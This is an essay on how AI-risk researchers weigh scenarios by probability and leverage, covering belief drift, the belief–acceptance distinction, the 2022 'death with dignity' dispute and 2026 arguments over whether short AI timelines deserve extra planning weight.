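# How acting on a high-stakes AI scenario can turn into believing it

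## Probability, leverage and acting on what one does not believe

People who try to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have to plan without knowing when very capable systems will arrive or what they will be like. Some plan for a future they do not think is the most likely, because they expect their work to matter most if that future comes. A researcher might put the chance that AI systems will do all the work of AI research by the end of 2028 at one in five, and still spend every working day preparing for it. This is no stranger than insuring a house that one does not expect to burn down.

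The worry is that the researcher's one-in-five estimate will rise without new evidence. After two years of drawing up schedules, hiring colleagues and giving talks on the premise that 2028 is the date, she may come to feel that 2028 is likely. If many people change in this way, their forecasts get worse, and so does the advice they give to governments and the public. Direct evidence that this happens among people who work on AI risk is thin. Most of the relevant evidence comes from laboratory experiments on belief change, and from climate research, pandemic planning and intelligence analysis, where people also have to plan for cases they do not expect. Interpreting it requires careful use of terms, because everyday language conflates several quantities that can change independently.

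### Credence, leverage and decision weight

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. A scenario is a course of events that may or may not happen, such as AI systems taking over all of AI research by 2028. A person's AI timelines are her probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. People often say that someone has "short timelines", meaning that much of the distribution lies in the next few years, but the phrase is too vague to be of much use unless the speaker names the milestone and the years. For example, someone can expect AI systems to write most software within two years but doubt that they will run a laboratory within twenty.

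Leverage is how much good one can expect an action or resource to do if a given scenario is the true one. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, uses the word in nearly this sense. It considers scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy conditional on one of them, leaving aside how probable that scenario is. Leverage therefore depends on the strategy as well as the scenario. Outreach to high-school students would do little good if full automation came in 2027 and a good deal more if it came in 2045, whereas detailed plans for using existing safety techniques would be most useful if it came in 2027. Forethought's estimates accordingly differ between kinds of work and between researchers and funders.

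The decision weight of a scenario combines the two quantities. It is credence times leverage, rescaled so that the weights of all scenarios add up to 1:

w_i = p_i L_i / Σ p_j L_j

Here p_i is the credence in scenario i, L_i is the leverage of work aimed at it, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the scenarios. Suppose there are only two scenarios, A with a credence of 20% and B with a credence of 80%, and that work aimed at A would do three times as much good if A happens as work aimed at B would do if B happens. The products are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 1.4, gives decision weights of 43% for A and 57% for B.

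The 43% has a legitimate use. If work on a scenario is worthless unless that scenario comes true, the decision weights are proportional to the expected returns on the next hour of work, here 3 to 4. So even with triple leverage, the next hour should go to the likelier alternative, and the 20% scenario would come first only if work on it had more than four times the leverage. Where returns diminish, it makes sense to split the effort. If the value of work grows with the logarithm of the effort spent, the best split matches the decision weights exactly, and a team with these views should put 43% of its budget into a scenario it considers 20% likely.

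### Counting the leverage twice

Someone on the team may remember the 43%, forget what it measured, and mistake it for the probability of the scenario. The next time she sets priorities, she multiplies by the leverage again, as the formula requires, and gets a higher figure, which she may also mistake for a probability. Each round multiplies the odds by three.

| Times the leverage enters | Odds for the scenario | As a probability |
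|---|---|---|
| None (her actual credence) | 1:4 | 20% |
| Once (the correct decision weight) | 3:4 | 43% |
| Twice | 9:4 | 69% |
| Three times | 27:4 | 87% |

No new evidence comes in during any round. The table is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that people compute decision weights and then mistake them for probabilities, and probably few people compute them at all. The example shows that the error has no natural stopping point short of certainty, because each round starts from the result of the one before.

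The slip is also easier to make than it looks, because the arithmetic is the same as for updating on evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard way to do that, multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the scenario is true than if it is false. A decision weight multiplies the odds by a ratio of leverages. Evidence three times as probable under the scenario would also rightly move someone's odds from 1:4 to 3:4. But leverage is not evidence about whether the scenario will happen, so a person who lets it change her credence is treating the importance of a claim as evidence for it.

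### Expected value belongs to plans

A related confusion can arise without repetition. Expected value is a property of actions, but people attribute it to a scenario when they say that one should "act as if" the high-leverage scenario were true because that is where the expected value lies. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) states the standard rule that an action is permissible if no alternative action has a higher expected utility, given the agent's credences and what she values.

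In an invented example, plan A is a crash programme built around the scenario. It yields +10 if the scenario comes true and −3 otherwise, because it uses up money and people that would have been needed at the later date. Plan B is work of more general use, and yields +4 if the scenario comes true and +1 otherwise. At a credence of 20%, the expected value of plan A is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, and that of plan B is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Plan B is better, and plan A is worse than doing nothing. Someone who acted as if the scenario were certain would compare 10 with 4 and pick plan A.

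Both plans are worth 2.2 at a credence of 40%, and plan A is better above that. The decision weight in the earlier example was 43%, just over this threshold. If a planner with a true credence of 20% used 43% in this calculation, she would count the leverage twice, because the payoffs of +10 and +4 already express how much good each plan does if the scenario is true. Plan A would come out at about 2.6 and plan B at about 2.3, so making this error once would be enough to switch her choice from plan B to the crash programme.

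Acting as if a scenario were certain does no harm when the plan that is best inside the scenario is also best outside it, and Forethought thinks many strategies do well across a range of dates. For example, work aimed at an early date also trains a research community that can work on other problems if the date turns out to be late. The harm comes from plans like A, which work well in the scenario but badly everywhere else.

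### Belief and acceptance

Much planning needs a fixed premise, so people may drop the 20% even if the correct procedure is to carry it through every calculation. A team cannot hire for a date that has a 20% chance of falling in 2028, with the rest spread thinly over the following decades; it has to put one date on the schedule. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means taking a claim as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. The modern distinction between belief and acceptance owes most to L. Jonathan Cohen, who drew it in a 1989 paper and then in a book, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), and to Michael Bratman.

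Cohen defines belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when the question comes up. Acceptance is a policy of reasoning from a claim as a premise in some setting, which a person can do without feeling that the claim is true. Alston quotes this definition of acceptance from Cohen's book in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. People can choose what they accept, but they cannot change their beliefs by deciding to. Cohen's example is a lawyer who accepts for professional purposes that his client is not guilty but does not believe it. Cohen also held that belief comes in degrees while acceptance is all or nothing. This difference may matter most here, because someone who gives a scenario a 20% chance and then accepts it as a premise no longer takes the 20% into account when reasoning from it.

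Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, put more weight on context. He held that belief aims at truth, does not vary with context, is not normally under direct voluntary control, and has to fit with everything else the person believes. By contrast, a person can choose to accept a claim for practical reasons that are not evidence of its truth. She can accept it in one context only, so what she accepts at the office need not be consistent with what she accepts at home.

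One of Bratman's examples is a building project. The owner has to decide whether to do all the work at once or in two stages, and he is not sure he has the money to do it all at once. The carpenter, the plumber and the others can give him only a range of likely costs. Running out of money halfway would be much worse than a needless delay, so in his planning he takes it for granted that every bill will come in at the top of its range. Bratman then imagines somebody offering the owner a prize for the closest guess at the actual total. The owner would reason differently for this bet because the estimate has a different purpose, even though nothing about the house has changed. An AI researcher who plans her work around 2028 but would bet on a later date is in the same position. As long as she would still make that bet, her belief has not changed.

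A person can accept a probability, and not only a certainty, as a basis for action. Lennertz describes someone whose credence that the lost keys are in the office is between 1% and 5%, and whose partner will help look for them only if they both proceed on 25%. If the help is worth having, Lennertz argues, it is rational to accept the 25% for the search. Cohen's all-or-nothing rule may therefore be too strict, and a planner could work with an inflated probability without changing her own estimate. It is less clear that this is safer, because an accepted 43% looks just like an estimate, while a false certainty is easy to recognise as a working assumption.

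### An objection, and what it leaves standing

Paglieri argues in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* that beliefs and goals explain Bratman's examples without acceptance as a separate state of mind. The owner of the house believes that bills at the top of the range are unlikely but possible and that they would ruin him, and he wants to avoid ruin. This explains his caution without adding that he "accepts" that the costs will be high. Paglieri finds it more natural to say that the owner does not want to take the risk. By the same argument, the AI researcher has a credence of 20% and a view about what is at stake, but nothing further that could turn into belief.

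Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* offers material for a reply, though its subject is whether people can have moral duties about what they believe. Soter grants that someone who believes a claim and someone who perfectly accepts it without believing it could behave identically, but she says they would reason differently. The believer draws the relevant conclusions automatically, while the accepter has to notice each point where her real belief would steer her reasoning, block its influence, and use the accepted premise instead. Soter and Lennertz both take from Bratman the idea that belief is the default background of thought and acceptance is a deliberate adjustment to it.

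The reply does not show that Paglieri is wrong about the house. When a person can keep the whole calculation in mind, including the probabilities and how bad each kind of error would be, his description fits her well and is also the simpler one. In a large plan, however, the premise operates separately from the calculation that justified it, whatever philosophers call the attitude behind it. Once a team has written "full automation by 2028" at the top of a document, its members reason from that sentence without considering the probabilities and stakes that led to it. A junior researcher may drop a five-year project because of that line without ever having seen the 20% estimate.

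### Acceptance without a purpose or an end date

A consequence of Paglieri's alternative account matters more here than his objection. He proposes that accepting a claim means being disposed to act on it if certain conditions hold, and that every acceptance has such conditions, even when nobody states them. Believing a claim means being disposed to act on it whatever the conditions. In his view, then, a person who endorses a claim unconditionally believes it, and calling her attitude acceptance adds nothing.

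In most of the standard examples, the person accepts the premise only for a limited time. The lawyer's premise lapses with the verdict, and the owner's lapses when the bills arrive. Alston's captain of a football defence settles on the play he thinks the other side is most likely to call and lines up his men for it without feeling sure, then finds out a few seconds later. "Assume that AI research will be fully automated by 2028" has no comparable boundary for someone whose whole career rests on it. She uses it to choose projects and advise students, and perhaps to decide how much to save for retirement. If she doesn't act on the 20% in any part of her life, nothing she does distinguishes her from a person who believes in 2028, and she has few occasions to notice the difference herself. This kind of acceptance is the hardest to keep apart from belief because she never faces a bet like the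 one that exposed the owner's real estimate.

Soter adds a psychological reason to the logical one. Monitoring and blocking one's own beliefs takes effort, and she expects it to take more the longer one accepts a premise and the more settings it is relevant in. She suggests that a person who foresees accepting something for years and in every setting might find it easier to bring herself to believe it, by seeking new evidence or rereading the old. Her support is indirect. Research has found that suppressing the expression of an emotion takes effort and worsens performance on other demanding tasks, and she argues that acceptance uses the same mechanisms. None of that research measured anyone's credence in a planning premise.

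Her account also counts against the simplest story of drift. When a person is too tired or distracted to keep up the effort, she falls back on her default belief, so the AI researcher would return to 20% rather than rise to 43%. Soter suggests another way acceptance could change belief. A person who reasons and pays attention in line with a premise for a long time will gather and weigh different evidence from a person who does not, and so may end up with different beliefs without intending it. Alston similarly remarks that acceptance can turn into belief as somebody goes deeper into a religion she had at first only accepted. Both are reasonable conjectures by philosophers, but neither comes with a measurement of how often this happens or how far it goes.

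### Belief drift and its look-alikes

Belief drift is a rise in credence caused by acting on a scenario or hearing it repeated, not by evidence for it. Because drift is defined by its cause, it is hard to identify from outside. If people who plan for a 2028 scenario give it a higher probability than others do, or than they once did, drift is one of several possible explanations.

AI systems have improved quickly, so a researcher whose credence in an early date has doubled over two years may have had good reason to double it. A move from 20% to 43%, for example, is correct if she has seen evidence that is three times as probable when the scenario is true as when it is false. One check is whether people who saw the same evidence but never planned around the scenario changed their credence as much. Soter describes a harder case, in which acting on the premise determines which evidence a person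 sees. Someone who works on early automation reads every report of rapid progress and perhaps misses reports of delay. Each report may be good evidence, but if she doesn't allow for how the reports reached her, her credence will rise further than a fair sample would have raised it, and the excess is drift.

Selection can produce the same pattern in a group without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that in a group of a hundred people, twenty give a scenario a 60% probability and eighty give it 10%, for an average of 20%. If a project devoted to the scenario recruits all twenty of the more confident people and eight of the others, the average credence inside the project is about 46%. These figures are invented, but this kind of selection is ordinary, because people who think a scenario is likely have more reason to work on it. A single survey comparing people inside a field with people outside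 it cannot distinguish selection from drift in individual beliefs. That requires measuring the same people's credences before and after they take up the work.

Deliberate emphasis is different because what a person says departs from what she thinks. A speaker who gives a scenario 20% may devote her whole talk to it because her listeners could do something about it and have not yet considered it. She is in the same position as Cohen's lawyer, and would still give the scenario 20% if asked privately or offered a bet. Whether such emphasis misleads people is a question about honesty and how audiences listen, and it can be a serious one even if the speaker's own judgement is intact. Listeners who often hear the scenario from someone they trust, without a number attached, may also raise their own credence in it, which would be drift even though the speaker's credence never changed.

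## Assuming that a rescue plan will work: the 2022 dispute over "death with dignity"

The researcher who plans around 2028 has adopted an alarming premise, but the same reasoning can lead to a comforting one. Someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly not survive advanced AI may feel that her work matters only in the few futures where some plan to prevent the disaster succeeds, and she may start to plan as if one will. If she comes to believe this, she will be too hopeful.

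Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked this kind of planning in a post on 1 April 2022. MIRI had worked for years on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved the problem, that nobody else was on course to solve it, and that the chance of survival was close to zero. He argued that people should therefore aim to help humanity "die with dignity", which meant making an honest and competent effort to the end. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, some readers wondered if he was joking. But *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a list of quotations from his conversations with other researchers, shows that he used the phrase seriously in late 2021. He said then that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that people could only prepare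 for an unknown miracle, meaning some way in which his picture of the situation was wrong.

### The argument that there is nothing to lose

Much of the post consists of questions from an imagined reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, despite strong arguments that it won't. If those arguments are right, he says, everyone is dead anyway, so he loses nothing by assuming they are wrong. When Yudkowsky rejects this, the reader appeals to expected utility, arguing that all the value lies in the worlds where his scheme is feasible.

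This is an extreme case of a decision weight. Suppose the reader gives his scheme a 1% chance of being workable. If nothing anyone does can help in the other 99% of cases, leverage there is zero, so the scenario where the scheme works gets a decision weight of 100%. The weight would be the same if he gave the scheme a one-in-a-million chance. Anyone who mistook this weight for a probability would immediately become certain that the scheme was workable.

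Yudkowsky first answers that a person who reasons from something she thinks is false has left the real world for one that is easier to save, and that dignity means continuing to live in the world she believes is real. This argument doesn't depend on utility, and it will persuade readers who already care about seeing things as they are. For other readers, he adds several practical arguments.

One problem is that the reader is wrong about how humanity would survive. Yudkowsky expects that if people do survive, something nobody predicted will have turned out easier than it seemed, and people who had kept an accurate view of their situation will have been ready to use it. Some favourable surprise is much more likely than the particular one that a scheme needs. In an invented example, the scheme has a 1% chance of being workable, there is a 4% chance of some other opening, and nothing helps in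 the remaining 95%. If general preparation would do as much good in the 4% as work on the scheme would do in the 1%, the decision weights are 80% for the unforeseen opening and 20% for the scheme, not the 100% for the scheme that the reader got by leaving out the 4%.

This seems to be the strongest of the arguments, because the mistake it identifies is in the reader's own calculation. It works only if people can prepare for an opportunity they cannot describe. Yudkowsky's examples include research on what goes on inside AI systems, which could give a clearer warning of danger and would plausibly help in many situations.

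Yudkowsky also doubts that people stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they assume that it is false too. Since all the assumptions have to be true at once, the world they are planning for soon becomes very improbable. He would allow a person one such assumption in a lifetime, and he says that people who think this way usually don't notice when they make another.

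The scheme's chances are probably also worse than they look. Yudkowsky compares alignment to building rocket prototypes or securing computers, where unexpected failures are normal, and thinks it will be harder than either because nobody can fully test a solution before depending on it. He suggests that a plan even he thinks is certain to work in theory might have a 50% chance in practice, and that a plan that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He offers no record of past schemes to support these figures. But if even part of this discount is right, the reader's 1% is too high before leverage enters the calculation.

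Finally, Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do harm, because the people who invent them tend to brush objections aside and because the schemes use up resources that other work needs. They resemble the crash programme in the earlier example, which lost 3 whenever its scenario didn't come true. People who say "we're all dead anyway" overlook that loss because they treat every other future as already worthless.

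### Measuring progress in log odds

Someone who gives up the comforting assumption still has to choose between projects, and if the chance of survival is close to zero, each project's effect on it will look like zero as well. Yudkowsky therefore measures dignity by the log odds of survival:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of survival. Doubling the odds of survival adds one unit, called a bit. If p is 0.1%, the odds are 1:999, and a project that doubles them to 2:999 raises p to about 0.2%, a gain of about 0.1 percentage points. If p is 50%, the odds are 1:1, and a project that doubles them to 2:1 raises p to about 67%, a gain of almost 17 points. Each project adds one bit, but the second adds about 167 times as much to the chance of survival.

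Counting in bits makes small contributions visible and shows how they add up. Ten doublings of the odds, or ten bits, would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to just over 50%. Counting in bits also removes the temptation to assume that the true chance is near 50%, where the same work would add far more percentage points. A doubling of the odds counts as one bit whatever the starting chance.

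Log odds can sometimes lead to the wrong choice, though, if they are treated as the final objective. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader compared a plan that gives a 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or at 1%. The gamble gives a higher average chance, 0.55%. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so a person who maximised expected log odds would choose the first plan, even though it makes humanity less likely to survive. Someone replied that probability is what matters in the long run, and that log odds are a short-run guide for when many small gains are still to come. Similarly, a gambler who expects to keep betting has a reason to stake only part of his money each time.

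### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who was also concerned with AI risk, responded in little more than a week with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He considered his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's but objected to the slogan, which he found depressing and which made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting.

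His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far enough behind will almost always lose if she plays cautiously to limit her losses. She does better to work out which cards could still win her the game, called her "outs", and to play so that she wins if she draws one. If one of the twenty cards left in her deck would save her, she can spend her turn preparing for it and still believe that she has a one-in-twenty chance of drawing it. In the terms used earlier, she accepts that the card will come without believing it, and she only has to accept it until the next draw.

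Ladish saw that people might hear this as permission to assume whatever suited them. He distinguished conditioning on a "comfortable improbability" from working on something that has to go right for humanity to survive. He argued that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to come together in time. For example, a team might build a test for deception in AI systems, knowing that the test will matter only if companies act on a bad result and still believing that they probably won't. If the team instead assumed that AI systems will turn out to be honest, it would be assuming away a difficulty the plan has to deal with, and it would have no reason to build the test.

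Several commenters thought the card game was the wrong comparison. A *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. What looks like an out may not be one, and the outs a person can think of may be a small share of those that exist. One commenter pointed out that people can assume no one else has a better idea without ever saying so, just by not asking. Another said that if one of the outs is that the next few turns go less badly than expected, playing for a particular card is usually worse than playing well in general. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about unforeseen openings. Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find, but said that increasing "dignity" is no easier, since people without a route to victory will probably lose under either slogan. He knew of no outs himself, and was working on things that an out might require.

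Other commenters feared that the slogan would encourage the mistake it warned against, despite Ladish's careful distinction. One imagined a hundred people with no shared leadership, each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way. Ladish replied that he had pointed readers to Yudkowsky's warning, and that he thought too few people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than people making dangerous ones. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that hearing Yudkowsky constantly say every plan will fail had hurt his motivation. The commenter answered that a plan that does great damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few misled readers could do more harm than many encouraged readers could do good. Ladish called the concern legitimate, and added only that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly.

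### Keeping both cases in the calculation

About a year later, Tamsin Leake used Ladish's phrase in a post for the error he had tried to exclude. Leake described people who were "playing their outs" by acting as if alignment were easy, because if it was hard everyone was doomed. One author's usage is weak evidence of how readers in general understood the slogan, but it matches what the sceptical commenters had predicted.

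By "hard" alignment Leake meant the problem as MIRI had traditionally seen it, in which powerful AI systems by default pursue things people do not care about and destroy what they do care about. Alignment is "easy" if some part of that picture is wrong. Leake proposed comparing two products:

p(hard) × value obtainable if alignment is hard

p(easy) × value obtainable if alignment is easy

These are credence times leverage, before rescaling. As with scenarios A and B, the likelier case can deserve the work even if the work achieves less there. Yudkowsky's imagined reader would have put the value in the hard case at zero. Leake thought p(hard) was large and had a research plan that seemed workable enough to keep the value in the hard case well above zero. Someone without such a plan could use the same formula and reasonably choose to work on the easy case, without having to believe that alignment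 is easy.

One commenter rejected the description of people playing their outs. He thought the evidence now favoured easy alignment, and cited a recent method of training language models on human feedback from the start. Whether or not he was right about the method, he was claiming to have changed his mind because of evidence. From outside, such a change can look just like drifting into a belief by acting on it.

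### What the dispute established about psychology

The claims about expected utility do not depend on how people's minds work. The reader's argument fails if other futures offer some chance of doing good, or if his scheme would do damage in them, and anyone can check this with their own numbers. The claims that people pile up assumptions without noticing, or lose heart when they hear the word "dying", do depend on psychology, and the participants supported them with their own experience and what they had seen in others. A short restatement of Yudkowsky's post, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, calls it a fact of human psychology that people facing near-hopeless odds will often do nothing, but gives no data. Ladish was confident only that the dignity slogan was bad for him, and did not know how much it affected others.

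The nearest thing to a measurement came two years later, in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (Raemon, 2024), which described an exercise with the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally experiment as they go, but here they had to write a complete solution before making a move and give a probability for each step. Three fairly junior alignment researchers did the exercise separately. Each said that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. When the plan failed, they found another assumption and repeated the process. They made nine predictions in total, one of them at 60%, and all nine were wrong. If the stated probabilities had been accurate and the predictions independent, all nine would fail about once in 40,000 tries.

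A later group with more experienced and more pessimistic members did better. One member solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of their chances. The sample is tiny, and Raemon notes that a puzzle is more deliberately counterintuitive than most real problems, although it also gives clearer feedback.

The exercise also differs from the AI case because the players knew the level had a solution, which makes their reasoning less foolish. If a solvable puzzle can be solved only when an assumption is true, the assumption must be true, so the players' need for it was some evidence in its favour. Their mistake was to think they had found all the possible solutions, which supports the commenters who said that people do not know their outs. Nobody has guaranteed that alignment has a solution, so needing an assumption to be true is much weaker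 evidence for it there.

The exercise also doesn't show belief drift in the strict sense, because the players gave their 70% estimates before they had acted on the assumption or heard it repeated. Raemon had no comparison group of people who rated the same assumptions without needing them for a plan. Experiments on self-persuasion can include that kind of control.

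## The argument that short AI timelines deserve extra weight

Yudkowsky's imagined reader could put all his effort into one unlikely scheme only because he had written off every other future. Some people who work on AI risk apply a milder form of this reasoning to timelines. They accept that AI may take decades to transform the world, but think their work would do more good if AI took only a few years, so they spend more time preparing for short timelines than the probabilities alone would justify. Whether they should depends on how much the value of their work differs between short and long timelines, and people who have tried to estimate the difference disagree even about which timelines make the work more valuable.

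### Two early essays on when to work

The philosopher Toby Ord gave little support to hurrying in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), a paper on threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later, but that helping a movement grow, or steering it in a better direction, could be worth ten times as much if people did it early. A recent survey of 174 experts had given 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. For a risk 25 years or more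 away, Ord advised people to build up skills, money and influence, and to leave most direct research for later.

If the danger is five years away, the same reasoning implies that direct research should instead start at once, because people can already see the danger fairly clearly and a growing movement has little time to produce results. Ord's considerations show how to prepare for each possible date, but not how to divide effort between the dates.

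Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, favoured working on risks that might arrive early. Nobody knows when each risk will arrive, but if one arrives late, many more people will have worked on it by then. Extra work on a problem tends to achieve less the more others have already done, so preparing for an early arrival tends to achieve more. He suspected that too little effort was going into preparing for early AI, even though he thought early AI was unlikely.

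An invented example shows how these reasons combine. Suppose people will have put 1,000 years of work into AI safety if AI arrives early and 5,000 if it arrives late. If the value of work grows with the logarithm of the total, one more year is worth about 1/1,000 in the early case and 1/5,000 in the late case, so leverage is five times as high in the early case. If early arrival has a 20% chance, multiplying each probability by its relative leverage gives 0.2 × 5 = 1 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival. Early arrival therefore gets 1/1.8, or about 56%, of the decision weight. A person could reasonably spend most of her time on the early case while believing there is an 80% chance that AI will arrive late.

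The result depends on the logarithm. If each year of work achieved as much as the one before, the totals wouldn't matter and the early case would have no extra leverage. It could even have less, because, as Ord noted, some research has to go through a long series of stages one at a time. If 1,000 years of work can't get through them in time, one more year may achieve nothing.

### The argument in 2026

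In 2026 Oscar Delaney listed reasons to focus on scenarios where AI transforms the world early, and reasons to focus on later ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued the same year that most people should focus on the early scenarios. Both cite neglectedness. If AI transforms the world soon, few people will have had the chance to work on making it safe, and those who take this possibility seriously have unusual influence because most of the world doesn't. The argument is sound as long as extra work brings diminishing returns, but it weakens as people act on it. If half the field has already moved to the early scenarios, a newcomer will find them less neglected than she had assumed.

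Both also mention that the near future is easier to predict. Someone planning for 2028, unlike someone planning for 2045, can name the companies, the technology and probably the government she will have to deal with. This is Ord's point about short sight, and his exception still applies. Money, skills and political influence keep much of their value even if nobody can foresee how people will use them.

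Greenblatt adds that early arrival is more dangerous and that most kinds of work have more leverage in dangerous worlds, though he says this depends on his views about the risk. Doubling the odds of survival raises a 50% chance by almost 17 percentage points, but raises a 90% or 5% chance by fewer than 5. A researcher who thinks the chance of survival is 50% with early AI and 90% with late AI should therefore find over three times as much leverage in the early case. Another who thinks it is 5% with early AI and 50% with late AI should find over three times as much in the late case. Delaney's list covers this pessimist under "playing to one's outs", which here means planning for late dates.

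A more optimistic person has a further reason to look at early dates, because they may contain most of the danger. Suppose she thinks AI has a 20% chance of coming early, and that it would end in catastrophe 30% of the time if it does and 5% of the time if it comes late. The total risk is 6% + 4% = 10%, and 60% of it comes from the early case. That 60% is the probability that AI came early, given that a catastrophe happened. Someone who hears "most of the catastrophes happen early" could remember it as "AI will probably come early". This mistake seems easier to make than misreading a decision weight as a probability, because the 60% already is one.

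The last main reason is that plans can change. Delaney thinks it is easier to switch from a plan for short timelines to one for long timelines than the reverse, because long timelines leave time to start again. Greenblatt similarly expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines are long, and to do little harm. Delaney makes an exception for work like community building, which takes years and can't be rushed at the end.

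The option to switch is valuable only if the planner notices when the early date is becoming less likely. If her credence in that date drifts upwards while she prepares for it, she will switch late or not at all. Anyone who gives short timelines extra weight because of this option therefore has to assume that the drift is small.

### What the future is worth if people survive

Forethought challenged the case for early dates in January 2026, in its note comparing full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. People who make that case usually ask how much they can reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Forethought points out that the benefit also depends on what happens afterwards:

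value of the future = P × V

Here P is the probability of avoiding a takeover, and V is the value of the future if people avoid one. Work that raises P has "takeover impact", which equals V times the rise in P. Work that raises V, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup, has "trajectory impact", which equals P times the rise in V. So preventing a takeover achieves less if the survivors are likely to end up under a dictatorship, and preventing a dictatorship achieves less if a takeover is likely anyway.

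Forethought expects V to be highest for the middle date. If automation comes by 2027, AI will probably improve very fast, institutions will have little warning, and a few people could gain control. A later date gives society longer to prepare, but it also makes China more likely to lead and leaves more time for a war or an engineered pandemic to happen first.

Mia and Will at Forethought quantified this in an appendix. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one, and estimated the chance of overcoming each of four obstacles to it. Each estimate assumes that people have avoided a takeover and overcome the obstacles listed before it.

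| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures to reflect well or to combine different values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
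| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The last row multiplies the figures above it. Forethought prints 0.14 for Mia's 2045 estimate, apparently by mistake, and 0.043 for Will's, but neither difference affects the comparison between 2027 and 2035. The future is worth about 30% more with the later date on Mia's figures and a little over 50% more on Will's. On Will's figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 case for the early date to have more leverage. This leaves out how likely each date is. Someone who thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027 would need a cut of about 3 points in the 2027 case to justify putting the early date first.

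The 30–50% figure is a rough estimate. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of early futures, but that row gives 2035 an advantage of only 5–8%. Most of the difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, although the values row partly reflects less extreme concentrations of power. Mia calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure of his numbers for reflection. Before the exercise, they had expected the latest date to look best, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the earliest date first. The estimates are therefore a poor reason to prefer 2035, but they do show that comparing only reductions in risk leaves out a factor that could change the answer.

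How much risk a person can remove also depends on what she can contribute. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately would clear the 1.5-point bar and should focus on early dates. Funders probably wouldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start projects or train people. With a later date, they could build up gradually and perhaps pay for many AI workers, safely under human control, to do the research. Forethought also notes that the movement it belongs to has grown by 10–25% a year. If that growth continued for eight years, the movement would have between two and six times its current resources. For work on trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on the latest date, since P is higher then.

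So a researcher, a funder and someone working to prevent coups could agree on every probability and still plan for three different decades. We could infer little about their beliefs from their plans. To look for drift, we could instead compare researchers with funders who started with the same views and saw the same evidence. If people come to think a scenario is more likely because they have more leverage in it, the researchers should come to expect AI earlier than the funders do.

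### Hedging and betting

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord returned to the subject and gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He argued that most people should have a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident that the others are wrong, and many of those experts are themselves very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to become as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then, and his 80% interval extended beyond 2050.

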